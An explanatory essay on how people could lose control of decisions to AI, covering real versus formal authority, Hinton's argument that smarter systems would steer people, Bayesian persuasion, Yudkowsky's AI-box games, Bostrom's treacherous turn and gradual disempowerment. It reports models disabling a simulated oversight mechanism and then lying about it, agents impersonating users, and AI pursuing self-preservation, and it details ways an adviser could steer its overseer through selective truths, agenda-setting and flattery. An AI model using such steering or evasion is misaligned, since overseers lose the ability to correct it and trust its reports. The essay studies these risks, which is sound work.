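# Losing control of decisions to AI: steering without force, and oversight that fails unnoticed

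## What it means to lose control of decisions

Losing control of decisions to AI means that AI systems come to settle the questions that matter to people, without force or threats, because they make better decisions than people do or appear to. Some researchers expect capable systems to do this by influencing the people who supervise them. Others think no influence would be necessary, since competing companies and governments have strong reasons to hand decisions to whatever decides best. Sceptics doubt both accounts. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as deciding, and a recent court case in the United States shows why that is not obvious.

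In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon, who ruled on the lawsuits that followed, called it the largest mass termination of awarded grants since the agency's founding in 1965 (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Officials had used ChatGPT to find grants that concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, the Associated Press reported (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The grants labelled this way included one for an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The agency's acting chairman then sent the termination letters.

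Government lawyers argued that if grants were sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it, not the government. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project." That seems right as law, and it makes the government answerable for the cancellations. But it leaves open whose judgment determined what happened to each grant. A clearer case would be an official who receives an AI system's recommendation on every file, has ten minutes for each, and signs them all. The decisions wouldn't be valid without her signature, but anyone who wanted to predict them would study the system rather than her.

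### Advice, authority and effective control

Formally, the system in that office only advises, and the official holds decision authority, the power to settle a question. In practice she defers to the system, meaning that she accepts its answer in place of her own judgment. There has been no handover, which would be a deliberate transfer of her authority, for instance through a new rule that the system's output takes effect without a signature.

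Economists had a theory of this gap long before AI advisers existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among at least three projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost in time and effort of g(E). The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her best project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes the project he likes best, which brings her αB on average; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. Her expected payoff is

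E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

An uninformed boss does best to approve the proposal, because her expected payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing, and choosing blindly herself could be disastrous. So with probability (1 − E)·e the subordinate makes the decision, although the boss keeps the right to overrule him throughout.

Differentiating the formula with respect to E gives (1 − αe)B, her gain from a little more checking before subtracting the effort involved. Suppose α = 0.9. If the subordinate knows the answer half the time, this gain is 0.55B; if he knows it 99 times in 100, it is about 0.11B. The better the adviser, and the closer his aims to hers, the less she gains by looking for herself, even though nobody in the model lies or is lazy. Aghion and Tirole add other conditions with a similar effect, including too many matters under one boss, urgent decisions, and several superiors who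 must all agree before any of them can intervene. They treat the result as a trade-off rather than a malfunction, because a subordinate with real authority shows more initiative but the boss loses control.

Their subordinates are people with careers and private interests, so applying the result to software is an analogy. But the result comes from unequal information, which can exist even when the other party isn't human.

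### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

So far nobody has tried to influence the official. A system might also steer her, which means changing what she chooses, without force or threat, by shaping the options, information or framing she receives. Steering includes a good deal of ordinary, harmless influence. If you are about to buy a used car and a friend shows you a mechanic's report on the gearbox, and you drop the plan because of the report, he has persuaded you by giving you a reason that you weighed. If he wants the car himself and keeps hinting that you are hopeless with machines until you leave the choice to him, he has manipulated you. Manipulation is steering that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it. If he threatens to tell your employer a secret unless you withdraw, he is using coercion.

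*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten common tactics of manipulation. One is making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. Others include guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power, like persuasion, coercion and physical force, and warns that telling these apart is important and difficult.

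The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, similarly defines it as influence in pursuit of a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. Guilt trips and nagging do not fit these definitions well, because their targets usually notice them, yet most people still call them manipulation. Hidden manipulation still matters most for control of decisions, because a person who notices the pressure can at least push back.

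Framing raises another difficulty. Patients seem more willing to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to say something. Some philosophers infer that choosing a frame on purpose cannot be manipulative, since some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but a man still does wrong if he uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. An AI system that summarises a file for an official is in the surgeon's position, because it has to put something first and leave something out.

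### What there is to lose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for never defining control. It defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. On this account, control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the parts must not conflict with the goals of the whole. A delivery company, for example, depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time.

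The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening still runs, but the official performs only the last of these functions. She can stop a decision by refusing it, but she sees only the system's summary of each case, and the system has already decided by the time the case reaches her.

Chin and colleagues draw two conclusions that many discussions miss. First, control is relative to who has it and at what level. A minister may be in control of a policy while an official has lost control of the files, or the other way round. Second, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check has lost some of its ability to find out what happened, even though no AI is deciding its cases.

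Most authors who write about AI use "loss of control" in a narrower sense, to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop what AI systems do in matters that affect them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people watch a system and can correct, refuse or stop it.

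### Active and passive loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people can lose control, using a distinction from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, the system acts to avoid or oppose human oversight, for example by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check or reverse in practice.

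Loss of control is active when a system steers its supervisor so that she never uses her veto, even if its methods are gentle, and passive when an official signs because the advice has always been good. The two cases could look the same from the outside.

Evidence about one kind of loss of control, active or passive, does not carry over to the other. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 for signs of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They assessed only the active kind and excluded delegation. Bengio and colleagues also restrict their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios, and cover part of the passive kind elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. Neither work's conclusions about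 loss of control therefore apply to the whole danger.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control would require three things together: AI capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A system could have the capabilities without the propensity, just as most bank clerks who know how to falsify the books never steal anything.

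Experiments often bear on only one of three factors: an AI's capability to undermine human control, its propensity to do so, and its opportunity. In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. This is evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of propensity, because the models had been told to put the goal above everything else. A propensity can also arise without anyone asking for it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what its operators permit it to do, so a system with broad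 access to a cloud computing platform has many more opportunities than a customer service chatbot.

Passive loss of control requires much less than the active kind. The system has to be good at its job, or look good, and people have to keep giving it work, but it doesn't need any tendency to resist them. Finding that a model never schemes would therefore be nearly irrelevant to the risk of passive loss of control, even though it would be reassuring about the active kind.

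Of the three conditions, capability has changed most visibly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or running software. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably completed some programming tasks of about half an hour, but not longer ones. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams regularly complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a full day or longer. The longer an agent works, the more choices it makes between human checks.

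### The argument in outline

With these terms in hand, the argument for losing control of decisions without force goes roughly as follows.

1. AI systems come to give better answers than people on more and more of the questions that matter, or answers that people cannot tell from better ones.
2. People defer to them, because the answers are usually right and because those who stop to check fall behind competitors who don't.
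3. Effective control moves to the systems while formal authority stays where it was. A system may bring this about by steering, much as an adult steers a small child in the comparison that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses, or it may follow from delegation alone, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment.
4. Human oversight misses the change. The people who do the checking get their information from the systems they check, and the signatures and procedures are all still in place.
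5. When people want the decisions back, they no longer have the skills, the information or the bargaining position to take them.

A reader can agree that AI will often make better decisions than people and still reject the conclusion. The main disagreements are about what follows from this.

The first dispute is over whether hidden steering works. Laboratory subjects change their minds after talking to a chatbot, but a minister also has rivals, advisers and a press office pushing in other directions. If steering fails outside the laboratory, that would weaken Hinton's version of the argument but not the version that needs only delegation.

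That version depends more on whether people keep judging for themselves. People can follow good advice without giving up their judgment, as patients do when they follow their doctors but sometimes ask for a second opinion. The failure that would matter is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. How common it is, and whether training or better design reduces it, are empirical questions.

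People also disagree about whether oversight would notice a loss of control. Optimists point to audits, monitoring software and courts like the one in New York, which caught the cancelled grants about a year after the letters went out. Pessimists answer that the grants were an easy case because any reader could see the mistakes, and that reviewers who cannot tell good decisions from bad ones will approve both.

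Finally, the two sides differ over whether people could undo the transfer. How much everything else matters depends on this. A ministry that can switch its system off on Monday and have competent staff deciding cases by Friday has delegated some work and can change its mind. If the staff left years ago and nobody else understands the cases, the ministry still has the right to switch the system off, but doing so would leave it unable to decide anything.

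## The case that a smarter system would steer people as adults steer children

Geoffrey Hinton expects trouble sooner than that, while the ministry still has its staff and the switch still works. He argues that someone has to be in charge of the switch, and that a system far more persuasive than any human would talk that person out of using it. He made this argument in an interview on the American programme *Firing Line*, which 观察者网 published in Chinese as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

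### The argument in four premises

Hinton often makes his case in talks and interviews, where it is easy to lose track of the argument. In Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, a critic who likes Hinton's politics could not follow how he gets to the rise of the machines. The strongest form of the argument needs four premises.

1. A system much smarter than people can predict their reactions, and can persuade them more effectively than they can resist.
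2. Whatever goal the system has, control over people and resources would help to achieve it, so the system comes to seek control.
3. People cannot recognise influence from a mind far above their own, so they don't correct for it.
4. People operate the power stations, the data centres and the armies. A system that can influence those people needs no machinery of its own.

If all four hold, the system decides what happens and never has to threaten anyone.

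Hinton bases his claim about persuasion on how much these systems read and how quickly they share what they learn. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him saying that models can learn manipulation from all the novels there ever were and "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Hinton also compares a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million and so notices patterns the first never could. Something similar might apply to persuasion. A salesman learns what works on nervous buyers from a few thousand conversations, but a model with hundreds of millions of users could learn it from vastly more, and every copy could have the lesson at once. On *Firing Line*, Hinton said that today's systems are roughly as good at persuasion as humans, and improving. Experiments can measure how such systems affect people's opinions now,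 but not what a system far smarter than us could do.

An AI agent could seek control without malice. An agent organising a conference will do the job better with access to the budget, and won't finish it if someone switches it off halfway. Money, access and continued operation are useful for nearly any task, so an agent that plans well may pursue them as subgoals, or steps towards the goal people gave it. Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that smart agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models…*). He has since said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

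This step is weaker than it looks. Control can be useful to a system without the system seeking it, because what a system seeks depends on how its developers trained it. A chess program would win more games if it bribed its opponents, but it doesn't, because its search covers only moves on the board. Agents that plan over many steps with access to email and money are closer to Hinton's picture than a chess program is. How much closer is an empirical question about propensity, which Bengio and colleagues separate from capability.

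The premise that people won't notice the steering is stronger than the argument needs. The woman at the switch might know that the system is trying to persuade her, find its reasons excellent, and leave the switch alone. Secrecy matters more for everyone else, because nobody will replace her if neither she nor her colleagues can tell that anything has happened.

Hinton illustrated the premise about levers with a political example in 2023, saying that anyone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. This is probably the least controversial of the four premises, since leaders have always acted through other people.

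### How the comparison changed between 2023 and 2026

Hinton illustrates this with small children, and the child's role has changed over the years. In a May 2023 talk, he warned that people would not realise what was going on, like a two-year-old who is asked "do you want the peas or the cauliflower" and doesn't know that he could refuse both (transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*). Later in the talk, he described a two-year-old who objects to things his father does and makes rules for his father, who works out how to live with the rules and still go where he wants. Hinton meant this as a reason to doubt that technical guardrails would hold.

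That October, when asked about rogue systems on the television programme *60 Minutes*, he said they would be able to manipulate the people who might turn them off (Hogg 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*).

Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, paraphrases Hinton as saying at a conference in August 2025 that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something by promising sweets. At the same conference, he asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them, according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that supervising a much more intelligent system is like "asking a five-year-old child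 to supervise an extremely tough adult", except that the gap could be far larger. Field also quotes him as saying that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones.

The later versions of the analogy are better arguments. Much of a parent's power over a two-year-old has nothing to do with intelligence. The parent is bigger, controls the food, and can carry the child out of the supermarket when persuasion fails. An AI adviser starts with none of these advantages. In the playground version, Hinton removes most of them by making the adult an employee, so the children have the authority and the adult can rely only on her intelligence. By 2026 the child is a supervisor, in nearly the same position as the official who signs every file, and the question is whether the child's approval of the adult's work means anything.

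### How to steer someone

Hinton says little about technique, but the ordinary methods are familiar, and none of them requires a superhuman mind.

The parent with the vegetables chooses the child's options. She works out what he would choose if he could have anything, leaves that out, and offers two things that she can accept. The method works because the child really does choose between them. The order of the options can matter as much as the list. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on three plans. Ana ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever plan enters last wins, so an adviser who sets the agenda can choose the result without changing anyone's mind.

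Framing works by setting the baseline from which people judge a change. Suppose that after two hospitals merged, 97 per cent of an area's 40,000 patients would live within half an hour of an emergency department, down from 99 per cent. The number living further away would triple, from 400 to 1,200. A reader who sees the percentages first sees a service that stays almost complete, while one who sees the tripling first sees a loss and starts looking for ways to avoid it. An adviser who knows which kind of statement worries a particular minister can choose which to present first.

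Sweets work on a child as a reward, and a system can reward an adult less obviously. When the official agrees with it, her files close early and its drafts make her look good to her superiors. When she objects, she gets four more pages to read, and after a few months objecting feels like a mistake. Flattery also helps, because someone who is told she has a good eye for essentials has less reason to go through the details. Nobody has to plan this, because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people tend to rate pleasant answers well. Field reports Hinton's complaint about the method, that producing answers people like doesn't guarantee that the system pursues the goals they intended.

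Gaining influence through trust takes longer. If an adviser has been right about 99 files, an official will probably sign the hundredth on its advice, and doing so is sensible, as it is for the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The adviser is steering the official if it gives sound advice where people can check it and slanted advice where they can't. Its long record of good advice is then no evidence about the files people can't check.

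Finally, people rely on what others think. If ten reviewers read a proposal separately and all approve, that is good evidence, because ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If one system runs all ten accounts, the reader mistakes one opinion for ten. Field describes an AI agent using this trick in a British safety test, where a second agent posed as a user of the software.

### An adviser that says nothing false

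Selecting true information deserves a full example, because it is the method that ordinary fact-checking is least likely to catch.

Suppose the official has 100 applications for a licence. She knows from experience that about 30 of the applicants are sound, but she can't tell which. She approves an application if there is at least an even chance that the applicant is sound. With no further information, she would refuse everyone and be right about 70 times. With complete information, she would approve only the sound applicants and be right every time.

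Now she gets an AI adviser whose developers scored it in training on how many applications it got approved. It reports all its findings accurately, but it also chooses which test to run. It picks one that all 30 sound applicants and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass. Half of the 60 who pass are sound, which meets her standard, so she approves all 60 and refuses the other 40.

She approved 60, twice the 30 that the facts support, although every statement she received was true. Her 30 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals make 70 correct decisions, the same number she would have made by refusing the whole pile unread.

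The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published this result in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, knows how the test works and reasons without error, yet the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. Better reasoning would not help her, because she would need a different test and has no way to order one.

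The adviser's influence also has a limit in this example. If a fraction p of the applicants are sound and the official approves only when the chance is at least t, the adviser can get at most a fraction p/t of the applications approved, as long as t is larger than p. With p at 0.3 and t at 0.5, that is 60 in 100. If she demands a 75 per cent chance, it falls to 40, and at 90 per cent to about 33. A demanding official is therefore much harder to steer by this method. Hinton's first premise is that a smart enough system could persuade people of nearly anything, but here, at least, the official's threshold limits what the adviser can achieve, however clever the adviser is.

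### Yudkowsky's box games and Bostrom's book

The worry that an AI could persuade the person who could switch it off is older than Hinton's version of it. In the early 2000s, some people who discussed future AI online thought the danger could easily be avoided by sealing the system in a "box" where it could only exchange text with a gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had been warning about advanced AI, replied that it would talk its way out, and he offered to demonstrate by playing the AI himself.

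The games were text conversations with a minimum length of about two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep taking part, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or other rewards outside the game, and won only if the gatekeeper chose to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played two games in 2002 against people who had said they would not give in, and won both. By his own account, he later played three more after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He won one, lost two, and then stopped.

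The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell how Yudkowsky won. He may have found an argument that would work on a trained official, or he may have relied on emotional pressure, or on something that works only in a game, such as the thought that a win for the AI would make people take the danger seriously. The gatekeepers were volunteers who already found the subject interesting, and they stood to lose at most some money and pride by letting the AI out. Still, some people who were confident that they would refuse changed their minds in an evening, and their opponent was only human. Others held out against him in the two games he lost.

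The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated these concerns more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, which generalizes Hinton's point about subgoals. He listed social manipulation among the abilities that could give an AI decisive power, and noted that an AI could use it to persuade a gatekeeper to release it from confinement. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. A weak system has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because cooperating is how it gets released, so its good behaviour in confinement is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

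Bostrom and Hinton disagree somewhat about where this leads. In Bostrom's main scenario, the system works in secret and needs people only until it is strong enough to act openly. After that, persuasion hardly matters. In Hinton's comparison, the children remain nominally in charge throughout, so there may never be a moment when anyone could see that they had lost control.

### What adults have that small children lack

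Unlike a three-year-old dealing with an adult, people dealing with a smarter system have parliaments, can get second opinions and consult written records, and can often take time before they answer. How much these advantages help depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

Institutions are the most obvious protection. A minister who has been talked into a bad plan still has to get it past a cabinet, a budget office and perhaps a court, and arguments that suit one of them may annoy another. But one system could advise all of them at once and tailor its case to each. A less obvious problem follows from Aghion and Tirole's point about subordinates with several superiors. Requiring many signatures makes it harder for a system to start something, but if the requirement also applies to shutting down a system that is already running, it makes the system harder to stop.

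Rival advisers would help the official a lot with her licences. A second system, from a competing company, could run a different test on the 60 applicants who passed and find many of the 30 who shouldn't have. Hinton's supporters can answer that the rivals may not be independent. Copies of one model share what they learn, as he stresses, and models from different companies can still miss the same problems if they learned from similar text by similar methods. Even with two honest and independent advisers, the official must decide which to believe when they disagree about something she doesn't understand, and she may choose the more persuasive one. That reply seems strong for questions far beyond her, but it is much weaker when one adviser can point to an error that she can see for herself.

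Adults also keep records, so they can compare what an adviser predicted with what happened. After a few years, someone would notice that half the licensed businesses were unsound. Hinton's side can reply that the file would show nothing wrong, because every statement in it is true and it doesn't mention the tests nobody ran. Both points are correct. People can detect steering from records when results come back and someone looks at them, as with licences, loans or medical treatment, but records are of little use for a decision about a war or a constitution, which happens once and has no comparison group.

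The remaining difference is how much time the gatekeeper has. One who could take a week and ask three colleagues would surely be harder to persuade than Yudkowsky's volunteers, who had to stay in the conversation. But delay helps only if the people she consults aren't getting their information from the same system, and a patient adviser can use the extra time to earn her trust.

Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones also needs qualifying, because less intelligent people constantly direct more intelligent ones. Clients direct lawyers who are cleverer than they are, and committees of ordinary politicians give orders to brilliant scientists. These arrangements mostly work because the client can change lawyers, sue for negligence or ask another lawyer whether the advice was sound. Nobody knows whether such safeguards would still work across a gap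 like the one between a child and an adult, and the comparison with children can't settle it, because three-year-olds have never had them. The comparison does show how easily one person can steer another who depends on a single source and gets no feedback. Some uses of AI already fit that description, but it would be a mistake to assume that a whole society does.

### AI mothers instead of AI assistants

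Hinton doesn't expect institutions to keep people in control. On *Firing Line* he said that people won't be able to keep an arrangement in which they are in charge and the systems follow instructions. He thinks the aim should be to make systems that people would want to share the planet with. On a GZERO Media programme (2025), he said that smarter things tend to be in charge of less smart ones, and that the only example he knows of the reverse is a mother controlled by her baby. This is the reasoning behind his slogan from Las Vegas, "AI mothers rather than AI assistants".

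A baby has no arguments or authority, but its crying works because its mother cares what happens to it. Hinton wants developers to build something like this care into AI, so that a system that could easily steer people would not want to steer them against their interests. He accepts that the system will be far more persuasive than people and tries to change what it uses that ability for.

Hinton doesn't know how to do this technically, as Shibu reports, and on *Firing Line* he called it possible but said there was very little research on it. His view of whether it would last has also changed. In August 2025 he thought that most caring systems would keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a sound reason to think they wouldn't give it up by choice, just as a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. But a system can also lose a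 goal by accident, through a careless change. By October 2026 he was less sure, and questioned whether a protective drive could endure in systems that rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relies on the news agency EFE.

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She also notes that the idea of a maternal instinct is disputed. Hinton could answer most of this by speaking of parents instead of mothers. Boran's other objection is harder to answer this way. She argues that a few companies decide what these systems are for, and that governance and accountability would do more about that than a metaphor would.

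Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and simulated care might not survive a change of incentives. A defender can reply that people need reliable protection, whatever produces it, and that hormones don't make every human mother reliable either. But the objection shows why it would be hard to tell a system that cared about people from one that had only learned to appear caring. The two would behave alike as long as appearing to care served the second system's interests, and a system as persuasive as Hinton predicts would be very good at appearing to care.

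The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, wants "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection bears most directly on control of decisions. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she chooses its food, its doctor and the country it lives in. Hinton considers it an advantage that you can't fire a mother as you could an assistant. If his proposal worked perfectly, people would be safe and well looked after, but they could no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that looked after them. Human mothers hand over control as their children grow up. Hinton expects the gap in ability between AI and people to widen, so it is hard to see what the equivalent of growing up would be.

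## The case that decisions would pass to machines without manipulation

Hinton's scenarios always contain a system that sets out to influence somebody. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose control of decisions even if no system tried to take it. They made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML published a version later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines become more competitive than people in nearly every role, including making decisions. Companies and ministries replace people for ordinary reasons such as cost and quality, and each replacement may be sensible on its own.

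This is passive loss of control across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the problem comes from how companies and governments have reason to use systems that work.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Versions of this idea circulated long before today's AI. In April 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted one in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* magazine. According to the passage he quoted, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until keeping society running took decisions too complex for any human. Machines would not seize power and people would not deliberately hand it over, but turning the machines off would by then "amount to suicide". The passage was by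 Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy had found it in an advance copy of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

Kaczynski also described a second possibility, in which a tiny human elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think this outcome is much more likely than the first.

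The passage assumes that machine-made decisions bring better results. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, asked what "better" would mean in practice. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure quickly, and helps less with everything else. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes. If it uses AI to look for ways to lower that number, the AI may well find that discouraging victims from reporting works as well as preventing crimes. At first, people would notice such failures and fix the measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need machines to fix the measures, and would have to judge those machines by some measure too.

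Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". His version does include manipulation, such as advisers convincing investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. But nobody has to plan the manipulation, since trial and error will favour it wherever it improves the score.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments and companies mostly produce things that people want, however imperfectly. They give some weight to the explicit control people have through voting and choosing what to buy, but more to the fact that institutions can't run without people.

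A company pays wages because it needs staff. The staff spend their wages on food and flats, so other companies produce both. Institutions also need people's judgment. A minister who wants to rig an election needs hundreds of clerks to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, stall or ring a journalist. A state that relies on income tax and might have to raise an army needs a population that is healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

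David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks liberal democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with stronger economies and better armies, and that moral progress played a much smaller part than people like to believe.

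The need for people's work can't be the only reason states look after them. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, severely disabled people and others who will never work again, because of law, family feeling and a sense of decency. Duvenaud could answer that these people have powerful allies, since a working majority pays for their support and expects to grow old itself, and that there would be no such majority if nobody's work mattered.

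Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. A government that sells oil needs less tax from them, and many political scientists have argued that such governments are less accountable to their citizens, although others dispute how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one, so institutions that were already sound can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, and in the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, it would not need them for that work either.

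### How competition removes the need for people

Suppose two insurers are the same size, but one has a person review every claim, while the other lets an AI system settle claims on its own, pays within minutes and charges less. The first will lose customers even if its managers are convinced that human review is worth having. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure in labour markets, government, culture and even friendship, and expect those who resist it to lose out eventually to those who don't.

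How soon decisions would pass to machines depends on how much human involvement slows a company's growth. If review slows the careful insurer's growth to 10 per cent a year while its rival grows at 12, it still has 37 per cent of their combined business after 30 years. If the rival grows at 20 per cent, the careful insurer's share falls to 7 per cent. The gap in growth will probably widen as AI improves, because a person who needs a day to check what a machine did in a second will delay a company more as the rest of its work gets faster. A regulator could close the gap by requiring review at both companies, and many countries regulate insurers in this way.

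Military decisions are a harder case because no regulator stands over states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines will conclude that they should replace the humans, and that declining to do so may look irresponsible. Operations then become too fast and opaque for meaningful oversight. The paper also points out that human control has helped to prevent nuclear war, and asks whether an automated system could leave room for disobedience. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Each side has good reason to want someone like Petrov on the other side, so the paper suggests that rivals might insist on human control in each other's forces. They would need some way to verify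 it, since the presence of a human operator is little evidence that the human makes the decisions.

Displacement could begin well before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the members of a team defer heavily to the assistant, the team's work may reflect values that none of them would have chosen, and the team may still win contracts. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reported an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. This is consistent with the early stage of displacement, but also with ordinary automation, which has been turning workers into supervisors of machines for two centuries. EconoTimes notes that the wider loss of influence is a possible future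 that nobody has measured.

### Why a careful reviewer would stop overruling

Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI. A conscientious official reviewing decisions inside one could choose to do the same after comparing an AI system's accuracy with her own. Suppose she and the system each answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant a licence. The system is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 85 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to err on a file the system gets wrong than on any other.

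| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Official right** | 8,075 | 425 |
| **Official wrong** | 1,425 | 75 |

She and the system disagree on 1,850 files, or 18.5 per cent. The system is right on 1,425 of those, or 77 per cent. If she has no other clue about who is right, she does best never to overrule it. Always following the system leaves 500 errors, while always keeping her own answers leaves 1,500.

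The result depends little on the assumption that the official's and the system's errors are independent. If the two never made a mistake on the same file, the system would still be right in 75 per cent of their disagreements, and that figure rises as they share more errors. So an official who never uses her veto is not necessarily showing automation bias, because she has no evidence that the system is wrong.

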